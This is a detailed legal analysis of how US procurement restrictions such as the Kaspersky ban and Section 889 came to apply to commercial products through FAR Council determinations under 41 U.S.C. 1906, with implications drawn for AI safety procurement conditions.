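# How US procurement restrictions reach commercial products: the Kaspersky ban, Section 889, Section 508 and the lessons for AI safety conditions

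## Why new procurement laws do not automatically apply to commercial purchases

Congress often attaches conditions to federal purchases that have little to do with price or quality. For instance, it forbids agencies to buy from certain firms or requires sellers to keep a drug-free workplace. Since 1994, federal law has presumed that new conditions of this kind do not apply when an agency buys something that companies also sell on the open market.

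Three requirements apply to those purchases anyway. One bans software from Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus programs. Another, Section 889 of a 2018 defense act, bans certain Chinese telecommunications equipment. The oldest, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. How these requirements overcame the presumption bears on whether Congress could make AI companies meet safety conditions before agencies buy their models. Those companies sell the same models to the public, so under the 1994 rule such a law would not automatically apply to agencies' purchases of them.

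### What a federal contract contains

Most executive agencies buy under a single rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA issue it jointly. Their heads sit on the FAR Council, which the Administrator of Federal Procurement Policy chairs, according to the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025).

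An agency begins a purchase by describing what it needs and issuing a solicitation, the document that invites sellers to respond. The solicitation includes two kinds of standard text from the FAR. Provisions govern the competition, such as how to submit an offer, and clauses become terms of the contract. Agencies usually cite both by number without printing them, so a short solicitation can bind a seller to a lot of text that it doesn't include.

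Sellers also make representations, which are formal statements of fact to the government. Under the current rewrite of the FAR, representations about the company as a whole go in its registration in the government's System for Award Management, and those about a single purchase go in that purchase's solicitation, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*. Companies worry about representations and certifications because a wrong one can lead to a false-claims suit.

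The company that signs the contract with the agency is the prime contractor. It often buys part of what it delivers from subcontractors, which have no contract with the government. A clause applies to them only through a flow-down, which requires the prime contractor to put the same clause into its subcontracts.

Procurement statutes mostly work through this paperwork. Congress passes a law, regulators write a clause or representation to carry it out, and contracting officers insert the text. The 1994 exemption applies when regulators write the clause or representation.

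### Commercial products and off-the-shelf items

A Federal Register (2021) rule sets out the current definition of a commercial product. It mainly covers products "of a type customarily used by the general public", or by private organizations for their own purposes, that a company has sold, leased or licensed to the public, or has offered to. It also covers new versions that will reach the market by the delivery date, modifications that customers in the market commonly get, and minor modifications made only for the government that do not significantly alter the product's non-governmental function. Commercial services have a separate definition, based mainly on competitive sales in substantial quantities at catalog or market prices.

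The phrase "of a type" can be read broadly. Levine (2018), in *Commercial Items*, describes a 2006 report by the Defense Department's inspector general on a contractor that insisted every spare part it sold to the department was of a type sold to the public. Most of the parts were items such as gearboxes and fuel controls for the F-16 and other military aircraft.

A commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) item is a commercial product that sells in substantial quantities and that the seller offers to the government without modification. Under the first COTS rule (Federal Register, 2009), the quantities test applies to the item, so a popular product qualifies even if a small dealer sells it. Only modifications made before the sale count, so a part that a subcontractor supplies unaltered is still a COTS item even if the prime contractor later changes it. Services do not qualify, because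 the statutory definition of a COTS item covers only goods. Two commenters asked regulators to include services in 2021, but the regulators refused because Congress had not changed that definition. A program on a disc therefore qualifies easily, but the same program rented as an online service may not.

### Why Congress created the exemption

The presumption dates from the *Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994*, which became law on October 13 of that year. According to the *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018), by a defense buying panel known as the Section 809 Panel, a fairly simple contract for a commercial item could carry 50 or more standard clauses before the reform, many of them triggered by the contract's dollar value rather than by the product. Some companies declined to sell to the Defense Department. Others set up separate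 units that dealt only with the government, to keep compliance costs out of the rest of the business. In a later volume, the panel added that companies feared "hidden compliance traps" in terms found only in government work.

A company with mostly private customers can easily avoid procurement requirements by not bidding. Makers of off-the-shelf goods told regulators during the 2009 rulemaking that government sales were typically a very small share of their revenue.

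The panel's diagnosis also explains why Congress chose a presumption instead of just repealing a few bad clauses. Most of the clauses served a decent purpose, but their combined effect was harmful. A legislature that weighs new requirements one at a time will keep finding them worthwhile, so the 1994 Act put the burden on whoever wants the next one to apply. Congress itself exempted commercial purchases from some existing laws and left others in place, and it set up a procedure for later laws. A 1996 act added a parallel procedure for COTS items.

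### The three sections, step by step

The procedure is now in 41 U.S.C. 1905, 1906 and 1907. Each section requires the FAR to list the laws that do not apply to a class of purchases. Section 1905 covers small purchases, which are those at or below a dollar ceiling called the simplified acquisition threshold.

| | Small purchases (1905) | Commercial prime contracts (1906(b)) | Commercial subcontracts (1906(c)) | COTS items (1907) |
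|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws covered | Procurement laws enacted after October 13, 1994 | Procurement laws enacted after October 13, 1994 | Procurement laws; the paragraph has no date | Laws placing government-unique requirements on sellers of COTS items, whatever their date |
| Who can keep a law in force by written determination | FAR Council | FAR Council | FAR Council, in a separate determination | Administrator of Federal Procurement Policy |
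| Other exceptions | Criminal or civil penalties; override clause | Criminal or civil penalties; override clause | Criminal or civil penalties; override clause | The same, plus small-business and bid-protest laws |
| Petition to list a law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The U.S. Code's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercial products and commercial services* defines a covered law, in section 1906(d), as one that the Council determines sets "policies, procedures, requirements, or restrictions" for federal purchases of property or services. A law that applies to everyone who sells a product, whoever the customer, is not a procurement law in this sense, so the exemption does not cover it.

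Two kinds of procurement law apply automatically to commercial purchases because of their own terms. One is a law that "provides for criminal or civil penalties". Levine, who helped draft the 1994 Act as a Senate staff member, explains that Congress feared accidentally excusing commercial contractors from penalties for fraud or other misconduct. The Act sets no minimum penalty, but the procurement law itself must provide for the penalty, so the general fraud statutes that apply to every government contract presumably do not count.

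The other exception is for a law that "specifically refers to this section" and provides that, "notwithstanding this section", it applies to contracts for commercial products or commercial services. Official summaries can omit part of this requirement. The preamble to the 2009 rule described the matching COTS exception as covering laws that refer to the section and state that they apply to COTS items, but it did not mention "notwithstanding". A drafter who relied on that summary could write a clause that does not meet the statute's requirements. A law that says only that it applies to "all purchases, including commercial products" does not refer to section 1906, so on the plain words it does not qualify.

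If neither exception fits, the Council must list the law unless it determines in writing that an exemption "would not be in the best interest of the Federal Government". The statute supplies no test for best interest and no list of factors. This is the door through which regulators brought both the Kaspersky ban and Section 889 into commercial contracts. (Defense-only laws have a similar statute of their own.)

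### A law that is missing from the list still applies

This exemption covers commercial sellers only if the Council puts the new law on the list. Sections 1905, 1906 and 1907 each provide, in effect, that the section does not make an unlisted law inapplicable. If the Council neither lists a covered law nor makes a determination, it has failed in its duty, and the law continues to apply in the meantime.

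Under sections 1905 and 1906, any person, including a company or trade association, may petition the Administrator of Federal Procurement Policy to act on a law that the Council has neither listed as inapplicable nor addressed in a written determination. The Administrator must then add the law to the list unless the Council makes a written determination within 60 days of receiving the petition. Without a petition, the requirement continues to apply for as long as the Council does nothing. Section 1907 has no petition provision.

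How well the default has worked is disputed. The Section 809 Panel counted 57 government-unique provisions and clauses in the FAR and its defense supplement that could apply to commercial purchases in 1995, and 165 by 2017. The number of clauses that a commercial prime contractor had to pass down to subcontractors rose from 4 to 22. The panel then looked for the legal basis of each of the 80 provisions and clauses in the FAR. None rested on a statute with penalties or on an override clause. Fourteen had a written determination, and the other 66 met none of the criteria in section 1906.

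Levine replies that a substantial number of the clauses the panel wanted to remove implement statutes older than 1994, which Congress had reviewed and deliberately kept. This explains some of the 66, but probably not all. The panel found 34 FAR clauses in October 1995, of which 6 had since disappeared or changed. Even if all the others are among the 66, more than 30 of the 66 were added later. Some of those will rest on executive orders, which section 1906 does not cover, so we can't tell from the count how often the Council broke the rule. The count does show that, as of January 2017, the written determination was the only formal exception that had put any clause into the FAR's commercial contracts.

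Levine also objects to treating every such use as an abuse. The panel had criticized the decision to apply anti-trafficking rules to commercial contracts. Those rules grew out of allegations that contractors had brought foreign workers to Iraq on false promises and then taken their passports. Much of the work, such as cafeteria service, could count as a commercial service, so a commercial exemption would have excluded some of the contracts that had prompted the rules.

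### One invented law, three purchases

Suppose Congress enacts a law in 2027 requiring anyone who sells software to a federal agency to publish a test report. The law has no penalties and does not refer to title 41.

An agency buys several thousand licenses for an accounting program directly from its maker, for more than the small-purchase ceiling. The Council determines that the law sets a requirement for procurement, which makes it a covered law. Unless the Council makes a written determination to keep the law, it puts the law on the prime-contract list, the contract gets no clause, and the company does not have to publish a report. The agency could not routinely ask for one either, because Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text on commercial buying, generally bars agencies from requiring technical information about commercial software that the seller does not customarily give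 the public. If the Council does make the determination, regulators write a clause and the company must publish the report. If the Council takes neither step, the duty to publish stands until someone petitions.

One more sentence in the law, imposing a civil fine for failing to publish, would have put it outside section 1906(d). The Council would then have had no authority under that section to exempt anybody.

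If the agency buys laptops from a manufacturer that installs a security program licensed from a smaller firm, the license is a subcontract, which the Council has to consider separately. The Council could keep the law applicable to prime contracts but list it as inapplicable to subcontracts. The laptop maker would then have to report on what it sells, but its agreement with the smaller firm would not require that firm to report.

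Under section 1906(c)(4), the subcontract exemption does not apply when the prime contractor resells or distributes another company's commercial products "without adding value". A software maker therefore cannot use that exemption by selling to the agency through such a distributor. But the reseller's own contract may still be exempt under section 1906(b), and it is not obvious how a duty would then reach the software maker.

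Last, the agency orders ordinary copies of a widely sold program that needs no changes. This is a COTS item, and every COTS item is also a commercial product, so the program is already exempt if the law is listed under section 1906. If the Council has instead decided to apply the law to commercial products, section 1907 gives the seller another chance at exemption, which the seller of a customized product does not get. The Administrator must decide whether the law imposes a requirement unique to the government. A requirement to publish a report only when an agency is the customer would seem to qualify, so the law goes on the COTS list unless the Administrator makes a second determination.

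Each section makes an exception for a law that refers to "this section", so an override clause that named only section 1906 could still leave COTS items exempt under section 1907 and small purchases exempt under section 1905.

### Where the lists stand after the rewrite of the FAR

Regulators first created the lists of laws that do not apply to commercial contracts and subcontracts in a rule in the Federal Register (1995). Congress called for a list for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items in 1996, but it did not appear until 2009. It had two entries, the Buy American Act's domestic content test and a paperwork requirement about recycled material. The Administrator determined that ten other laws would still apply to COTS items. Section 1907 gives the executive branch broader power over COTS items than it has over commercial products generally, because it covers old laws as well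 as new ones. Levine wrote in 2018 that the executive branch had never fully used this power.

All four lists now appear on a government web page, *Inapplicable Laws*. They are short, with 7 entries for small purchases, 14 for commercial prime contracts, 13 for commercial subcontracts and 4 for COTS items. Many entries concern matters such as contingent fees, audits and working hours. Some entries remove only part of a law. For the Fly America Act, which steers government-funded travel to US airlines, the prime-contract list removes the requirement for a contract clause but leaves the statute in force, and the Section 809 Panel could not see how this reduced anyone's burden. The Kaspersky ban, Section 889 and Section 508 are not on any of the four lists.

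The page exists because the FAR is midway through its first complete rewrite. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) launched the overhaul in May 2025, and its first phase bypassed ordinary rulemaking. According to the National Law Review, the FAR Council posted model text online, and agencies had 30 days to adopt it as a "deviation" from the official rules. The new Part 12, released on August 14, 2025, replaced its printed lists with a link to the web page. It also deleted two long-standing clauses, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12* (2025). One was 52.212-5, the checklist from which contracting officers had picked the statutory requirements for a commercial contract.

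The codified FAR did not change with it. Section 12.503 of the official text, *Applicability of certain laws to Executive agency contracts* (2025), still set out the prime-contract list in full as of October 1, 2025. Part 12 therefore exists in two versions, and virtually all agencies follow the newer one. Formal rulemaking to replace the deviations began in June 2026 (OMB, 2026). The proposal for Part 12 followed on September 18, with comments due by October 19 and no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). A link may not satisfy the statute, under which the FAR itself "shall include" each list.

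In its fall 2025 regulatory plan, the Council announced that it would use section 839 of the defense act for fiscal year 2019 to review the clauses that apply to commercial purchases. It aims to drop those within its discretion that do not directly make buying more efficient or effective. The Council cannot drop a requirement that Congress has protected with an override clause, but it presumably can drop one that applies to commercial sellers only because the Council once signed a determination.

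## Who extended the bans to commercial products: Congress or the regulators

A new procurement law can reach commercial purchases because Congress wrote an override clause or because regulators signed a determination. Congress banned Kaspersky software, but regulators decided that the ban would cover commercial products. They later did the same for both halves of Section 889. The contract text is the same whichever route is used, so it is easy to credit Congress with a decision that regulators made.

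### What the regulators wrote

Congress passed the Kaspersky ban in December 2017, as section 1634 of that year's defense act. It forbids the federal government to use the company's hardware, software or services from October 1, 2018. Regulators added the ban to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) through an interim rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab* (2018). In the preamble, they conceded that the law "does not specifically address acquisitions of commercial items". The FAR Council had determined that applying the rule to small purchases and commercial items was in the government's best interest, and the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy had determined the same for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items.

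Section 889 followed in August 2018. Part A stops agencies from buying certain Chinese equipment, and Part B stops them from contracting with companies that use it. Regulators implemented Part A through the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019) and Part B through the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), published that July. Both preambles contain the same two determinations and the same concession in the same words.

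In none of these rules did regulators argue that the ban carried penalties or an override clause. Their account of the law was also incomplete. In the Kaspersky rule they mentioned penalties as another way for a law to reach commercial items, but left the override clause out of their description of section 1906. In the two Section 889 rules the written determination was the only exception they named. (Section 508 is a separate case: regulators updated its rules in 2021 without a new determination.)

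### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning takes up one short paragraph in each preamble. For Kaspersky it runs as follows:

1. Buying the company's products exposes the government to "an unacceptable level of risk".
2. The risk is no lower because the seller also offers the product to the public, in the same form or a modified one.
3. The risk is no lower because the purchase is small.
4. Therefore it is in the government's best interest to apply the ban to commercial, COTS and small purchases.

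The conclusion follows only if the risk outweighs the benefits of exempting commercial purchases, such as more sellers and less paperwork, which Congress created the default exemption to get. Calling the risk "unacceptable" supplies that premise, because no saving could justify a truly unacceptable risk. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its first premise, and the next two only rule out possible excuses.

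An antivirus program that a foreign intelligence service can exploit is no safer on a government computer just because households use it too. Public sale can matter for other kinds of requirement. If customers would notice a defect and stop buying the product, its success in the market is some evidence of its quality, and the government can reasonably rely on that evidence. But private customers have little reason to check whether a product helps a foreign state spy on federal agencies.

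The argument fits Part B less well. Regulators kept the wording about "the equipment or service being acquired", although the risk in Part B comes from what the seller uses in its own business. A software company with Huawei equipment in its offices poses the same risk whether it sells a standard program or a custom one. The second premise is still true, but only because the risk does not depend on the type of product.

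Regulators dropped one sentence for Part B, which had ended the 2018 and 2019 paragraphs. It warned that, without coverage of these purchases, agencies "may face increased exposure for violating the law" and might unknowingly acquire banned items. The warning no longer fitted because an agency can violate Part B without acquiring anything banned.

### What evidence regulators gave

In the 2018 preamble to the Kaspersky rule, regulators cited no incident or intelligence finding, only the fact that Congress had enacted a ban. Two years later, in the Federal Register preamble to the Section 889 Part B rule, they recalled that US intelligence agencies had worried about Kaspersky executives' ties to the Russian government and about a Russian law that would compel the company to help with espionage. The Department of Homeland Security had already effectively barred civilian agencies from using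 the software.

Regulators made a much fuller case against the Chinese companies, but they made it in the section on the rule's benefits, not in the determination. They drew on the US counterintelligence strategy, the intelligence agencies' 2019 threat assessment, a House investigation of Huawei and ZTE, and a report on Huawei from a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center. The last was their source for the claim that Chinese law requires the named companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. For the other three companies that Section 889 names (Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua), they offered only general points about China like this one. This evidence addresses whether the equipment is dangerous, but not whether commercial purchases deserve different treatment.

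The same preamble also contains the strongest evidence for the opposing view. Regulators estimated that Part B would cost the public at least $12 billion in its first year and the government another $11 billion. They expected some contractors to leave the federal market, "particularly for commercial services and products". The default exemption exists to prevent such departures. In a single sentence, regulators called these costs justified by a "compelling national security objective", but that sentence concerns the rule as a whole. The published analysis considers two alternatives, issuing no rule and giving all agencies a uniform waiver procedure. It does not consider exempting commercial purchases from the rule.

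I think the Council largely treated the risk as settled, because Congress had already judged it unacceptable by passing the bans, and asked only whether commercial status changed anything. But every procurement law reflects a judgment by Congress that some harm is worth preventing, and selling a product to the public seldom removes the harm. If that were enough to justify an extension, the Council could extend any law with the same paragraph, and the 1994 presumption would have no effect.

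Kaspersky's antivirus programs are ordinary commercial software, so a ban that exempted commercial products would have left out most of what Congress was worried about. The preambles do not include this argument, though it is stronger than the ones they contain.

### A law that regulators extended only in part

If regulators can choose whether to apply a statute that doesn't mention commercial products, we would expect them to sometimes choose differently, and in 2015 they did. Two years earlier, Congress had passed a set of rules against human trafficking by federal contractors. One of them, section 1703, now appears in the U.S. Code as *Compliance plan and certification requirement*. It applies to contracts that call for more than $500,000 of services outside the United States. The contractor must certify, before the award and every year afterwards, that it has a plan to prevent trafficking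 and that, to the best of its knowledge, neither it nor its subcontractors engage in trafficking.

Regulators acknowledged in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Ending Trafficking in Persons* (2015) that the trafficking law Congress passed was also "silent" on commercial and COTS purchases. The FAR Council applied all of the new rules to commercial items. The Administrator applied them to COTS items too, except for the compliance plan and the certification. Because of those exceptions, section 1703 appears on the COTS list in *Inapplicable Laws*, unlike the two bans.

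The exception came from the White House. About three months before Congress acted, Obama (2012) ordered similar protections in *Executive Order 13627* and exempted commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) items from the plan and the certification. Regulators followed the order, and also reasoned that COTS sellers might find it costly and complicated to trace component parts through a global supply chain.

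The COTS exemption mostly cuts back a duty that the executive branch created, rather than one in Congress's law. The text of section 1703 bases its requirements on the value of services abroad, and COTS items are goods by definition. The executive order added supplies acquired abroad, and the rule kept that addition. Several commenters feared that the exemption would let service contractors escape, which mattered because unskilled service workers are the most vulnerable. Regulators replied that a contract to run a military base is not primarily a purchase of COTS items, and that any COTS items in it would be exempt only from the plan and the certification.

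The 2015 decision still shows that regulators can use a determination to exempt COTS sellers from only part of a law. The sellers had to obey the prohibitions, such as the one on confiscating workers' passports, and were excused only from the paperwork. Regulators could have tried to divide Section 889 the same way. Instead, they required every seller, including COTS sellers, to make a representation about banned equipment with each offer, and reduced that burden later. Tracing components is also a problem under the Kaspersky ban, which covers products that merely contain the company's software. When a commenter asked for a list of banned products, regulators replied in the final Kaspersky rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019), that products change too often for a definitive list to be practical. They nevertheless applied the ban to COTS sellers, repeating their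 2018 reasons word for word.

The "best interest" test is loose enough to support either result, so it does not explain why the outcomes differed. The difference is still defensible, since spying is a different kind of harm and no president had asked for an exemption from the bans.

### What would have happened if the Council had declined

If the Council had refused to make a determination, it would have had to put the ban on the list of inapplicable laws. Under the U.S. Code, a law properly on that list "does not apply to purchases of commercial products or commercial services".

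Both parts of Section 889 restrict what agencies buy or whom they buy from, so listing them would have exempted commercial purchases. An agency could then have bought commercial network equipment containing Huawei parts, and a company that sold it standard office software could have kept using Huawei equipment itself.

If regulators had exempted commercial purchases, the Kaspersky ban would probably have survived in a weaker form, because Congress prohibited use of the software as well as its purchase. The exemption would not obviously have let an agency install what it had bought. Regulators seem to have read the law this way too. They warned that agencies might violate it by accident, which makes sense only if the ban would still have bound agencies once commercial sellers were exempt. Those sellers would have had no contractual duty to keep the software out of their products or to report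 it, so agencies would have had to find it themselves.

A law that regulators leave unlisted still applies, so doing nothing has a different effect from declining to extend it. Regulators wrote in the Part B preamble that the prohibition would have taken effect on August 13, 2020 even without a rule, and that each agency would have had to work out its own way of applying it. Contractors might then have refused government work for fear of false-claims suits.

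### Whether a determination can be withdrawn or challenged

Section 1906 neither provides a procedure for withdrawing a determination nor forbids it. Agencies can usually reverse an earlier decision if they explain why, so the Council probably can too. Without a determination, the Council would have to list the law. Regulators would also have to remove the contract clause from the FAR, which normally requires public notice and comment. The Council is currently reviewing commercial clauses, so withdrawal is a real possibility.

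A seller has no easy way to force the issue, because a signed determination rules out a petition.

The bans may be open to challenge on one point, their application to commercial subcontracts. Section 1906 calls for a separate determination on these, but the published summaries for Kaspersky and Part A mention only contracts, although both rules make contractors pass duties down to their subcontractors. The signed documents may well cover subcontracts. If they don't, a supplier could petition to have the law listed as inapplicable to commercial subcontracts, and the Council would have to make the missing determination in time to prevent the listing.

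Section 1906 also does not mention judicial review. A judge who agreed to hear a challenge would have little basis for evaluating the decision, since Congress gave no factors for determining "best interest". The challenger's strongest points would be the reused paragraph and the failure to consider exempting commercial purchases. Even a win might not help much, because striking down the determination would not by itself put the law on the list, and the law applies until it is listed. The Council could also issue a new determination with better reasons.

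People who want a law to apply have a firmer textual argument. The exemption covers only a law "properly included on the list", so they could argue that the Council should not have listed a law that Congress had protected with penalties or an override clause.

| | Override clause | Written determination |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress | The FAR Council; the Administrator for COTS items |
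| When sellers learn the answer | When the law passes | When regulators issue the rule: 6 months later for Kaspersky, 12 for Part A, 23 for Part B |
| Reasons required | None | A written finding on the government's best interest |
| Can it cover only part of a law? | Yes, if Congress writes it that way | Yes, as in 2015 |
| Who can undo it | Congress | Probably the officials who made it |
| If regulators would prefer an exemption | The law applies anyway | They can decline, and the law goes on the list |

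### Should Congress leave the choice to regulators?

The best case for leaving the choice to regulators is that they can learn more than Congress knows when it votes. Both bans were single sections of very large defense acts. Even in July 2020, after four public meetings and industry events, regulators wrote that the costs of Part B were "not well understood". Officials who decide later can learn from sellers, treat small purchases and COTS items separately, and keep a prohibition while dropping its paperwork. They can also reverse themselves if the threat fades or the cost is too high. And because Congress wrote the 1994 rule, one can fairly read its omission of an override clause as a decision to let the Council choose.

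Regulators used little of this flexibility on the two bans. They gave one paragraph of reasons for small, commercial and COTS purchases together, and reused it for the other ban, which was of a different kind. They implemented both bans through interim rules, so the public saw the determinations only after officials had made them. The Kaspersky rule drew three comments, one of them off topic, and regulators changed nothing. A request for better reasons also had little success in a defense rulemaking described in the Federal Register (2024). A commenter wanted the Defense Department to publish a new proposal explaining its case-by-case decisions on clauses for commercial contracts, and the department answered that its earlier preambles had already described the analysis.

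The more serious objection concerns laws aimed mainly at commercial products. The decision whether to apply such a law to commercial purchases determines most of its effect, and a short finding by a few officials is a weak basis for that decision. The bans had the advantage that regulators agreed with Congress about the threat. A safety condition on AI models that companies also sell to the public would depend on the same kind of decision, perhaps under an administration that disliked the condition.

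## Bans on what is delivered: Kaspersky software and Section 889 Part A

A product ban forbids sellers from delivering a named supplier's goods to the government, either alone or as part of another product. The Kaspersky ban and Part A of Section 889 both work this way. They mostly don't restrict what a seller uses in its own offices, though Part B of Section 889 does.

Most of the difficulty in both bans comes from companies that sell a product without realizing it contains a banned part. This can easily happen with a firewall or a door-entry system, whereas few companies would knowingly offer an agency a Huawei router.

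### How Congress came to name one company

On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, which federal information-security law required civilian agencies to follow. Agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. The directive covered Kaspersky-branded products but not Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products, and it did not apply to national security systems.

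Congress closed both gaps three months later. Section 1634 of the defense act for fiscal year 2018 binds every part of the federal government and covers anything Kaspersky developed or provided "in whole or in part". The department could have withdrawn its directive at any time, but only Congress can repeal the statute.

Kaspersky sued over the directive and then over the statute. It argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. A district judge dismissed both suits in May 2018, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld both dismissals that November in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security*.

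The statute singled the company out, so the case depended on whether the loss of federal business was a punishment. The court compared the ban with historical punishments and looked for signs that Congress had meant to punish, but it gave most weight to whether the law reasonably served a purpose other than punishment, and found that it did. Congress had evidence that Russia could exploit the software to get into federal networks, and removing the software is an obvious way to protect them. Kaspersky argued that milder measures were available, but the court said Congress did not have to choose the least burdensome one. The challenge to the directive failed because, even if Kaspersky had won it, the statute would still have kept the company out of federal business.

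Kaspersky had little federal revenue to lose, since by its own account agencies held licenses worth less than $54,000. The damage to its reputation with other customers mattered far more, but the court did not think this made the ban a punishment rather than a security measure. In February 2020 a federal judge in Texas rejected a similar claim by Huawei against Section 889. Congress can therefore name a company in a procurement law if it is protecting the government rather than punishing the company.

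The Federal Register's *Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab* (2018), an interim rule, turned section 1634 into a contract clause. The rule took effect on July 16, 2018, eleven weeks before the ban. Regulators skipped the usual advance comment period so that agencies would not keep buying software they would have to replace in October. The Federal Register's *Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab* (2019) made the rule final in September 2019.

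In 2024 the Commerce Department went further and barred Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software or providing updates to anyone in the United States. That prohibition is not a procurement law, so the 1994 exemption does not affect it. It also leaves far fewer Kaspersky products on the US market for the procurement clause to exclude.

### Clause 52.204-23, part by part

One of the clause's two definitions is for "covered entity", which means Kaspersky Lab, any successor, any company that controls it, is controlled by it or shares a parent with it, and any company in which it holds a majority. Regulators later added that a successor includes the same business under a new name, such as plain "Kaspersky". That wording now appears in the codified text, *Subpart 4.20 Prohibition on Contracting for Hardware, Software, and Services*.

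A covered article is any hardware, software or service that meets one of these descriptions:

- A covered entity developed or provided it.
- It includes something that a covered entity developed or provided, even in part.
- It contains components that use hardware or software a covered entity developed, even in part.

The ban sets no minimum amount of Kaspersky code. If a firewall maker licenses a virus-scanning engine from Kaspersky, the firewall is a covered article, and so is any larger appliance in which another company uses the firewall's software. Read literally, the definition would also cover a product with a few lines of Kaspersky code in a component that nobody uses.

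The contractor may not provide a covered article that the government will use on or after October 1, 2018. It also may not use one in developing "data or deliverables first produced in the performance of the contract". A consulting firm that writes a threat assessment for an agency therefore cannot use Kaspersky software to write it. Only this second ban covers the seller's own tools, and it barely affects ordinary commercial products. A company that sells an agency an accounting program usually finished the program long before the order, so it did not first produce the program under the contract. The clause then restricts what is in the program, but not how the company made it.

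The clause requires the contractor to report a covered article if it discovers one during the contract, or if a subcontractor or anyone else tells it about one. It does not require the contractor to state in its offer that the product is free of covered articles. Under the 2018 version, the contractor had one business day to identify the contract, supplier, brand, model and item, and to pass on any available information about reducing the risk. Within ten business days after that, it had to explain how the article came to be supplied or used, what it had done to prevent this, and what it would change. Regulators lengthened the first deadline to three business days in 2023.

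The flow-down covers all subcontracts, including commercial ones, and each subcontractor must pass the clause on. An engine supplier three levels down therefore has a duty to report to its own customer.

Federal employees often make micro-purchases, the smallest federal purchases, with a government charge card and no negotiated terms, so there may be no contract to put a clause in. Regulators instead told the buyer not to purchase hardware, software or services "developed or provided by Kaspersky Lab". That sentence does not mention products that merely contain the company's code, although it refers the reader to the section that does. An employee buying a network device with a card has no practical way to check for embedded code anyway.

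The rule also left a gap in existing contracts. Contracting officers had to add the clause to open-ended ordering contracts before placing new orders, but for other contracts the rule said only that they should add it when extending the work by more than six months. One commenter worried that this left banned software in place. In the 2019 Federal Register rule, regulators replied that the statute had bound agencies since October 2018 whatever their contracts contained. That is correct, but contractors without the clause had no duty to report the software, so agencies had to find it themselves.

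### What the paperwork estimate counts

In the 2018 Federal Register rule, regulators estimated that 5 percent of the 97,632 entities that had won new awards in fiscal year 2017, or 4,882 companies, would each file five reports a year. At 1.5 hours a report, that comes to 36,615 hours a year, or about 22 minutes for each of the 97,632 entities.

The total is low because it covers only companies that find Kaspersky code. The time estimated for each report includes searching records, but the total leaves out companies that check their products and find nothing, even though that check is the only burden the ban places on most sellers.

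The 5 percent figure may also be too high. A contractor files a report when it finds banned software that it has already provided, so the estimate implies more than 24,000 such discoveries every year, which would mean the ban was failing on a large scale. Regulators gave no source for the figure, asked the public whether it was reasonable, and kept it in the final rule.

They had also asked how the government might keep a public list of products containing Kaspersky code, including whether resellers needed different treatment from manufacturers and how a company could show that a new version was free of the code. Nobody offered an answer. As a result, each seller has to investigate its own suppliers, and many sellers are presumably asking the same suppliers the same questions.

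### Section 889 Part A: a narrower test for parts

Since August 13, 2019, Part A has barred agencies from buying any product or service that depends on covered Chinese equipment or services, either because they are "a substantial or essential component of any system" or because they count as critical technology. A component is substantial or essential if it is necessary for the proper function or performance of a piece of equipment, system or service.

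Part A differs from the Kaspersky ban, under which any amount of Kaspersky code makes a product a covered article. A Huawei part brings a product under Part A only if it does something the product needs or counts as critical technology, which the current rules define by reference to export-control lists.

The definition reproduced in Part 40 of the *FAR Overhaul* treats the five named companies differently. It covers all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but covers video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua only when it is for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure, or other national security purposes. For all five companies, it also includes their subsidiaries and affiliates, as well as services that they provide or that use their equipment.

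After consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the FBI, the Secretary of Defense can add other suppliers that the Secretary reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government. So by 2018 Congress had already stopped relying only on its own list of names.

The law has two exceptions. The first lets an agency buy a service that connects to a third party's facilities, such as roaming or backhaul (the links between a phone company's core network and its local equipment). Without it, an agency would struggle to buy phone service for an employee traveling in a country whose networks run on Huawei equipment. The second covers telecommunications equipment that cannot route or redirect user data traffic or provide visibility into the data it handles, on the theory that such equipment has little ability to spy.

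Unlike the Kaspersky clause, Part A requires the seller to represent whether it will provide covered equipment or services to the government. If the seller states in its annual registration that it provides none, it need not repeat the details for each offer. A contractor that finds covered equipment during the contract has one business day to report it and ten more business days to describe its preventive steps. The Part A duties flow down to commercial subcontracts.

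### A rebranded camera in a door-entry system

Suppose an agency orders a commercial door-entry system. The seller assembles it from badge readers, a controller, software and cameras. The cameras carry an American brand, but Dahua made them.

The law covers equipment "produced by" Dahua, whatever brand it carries. Coverage would be less clear if an unrelated factory had built the cameras to Dahua's design, because the current FAR does not define "produced". A proposed rule would define it to include designing, developing and licensing intellectual property, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026), so those cameras would probably be covered too.

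The cameras clearly meet the purpose test because they protect a government facility. If they were recording wildlife for a research project instead, the seller could reasonably argue that Part A did not apply.

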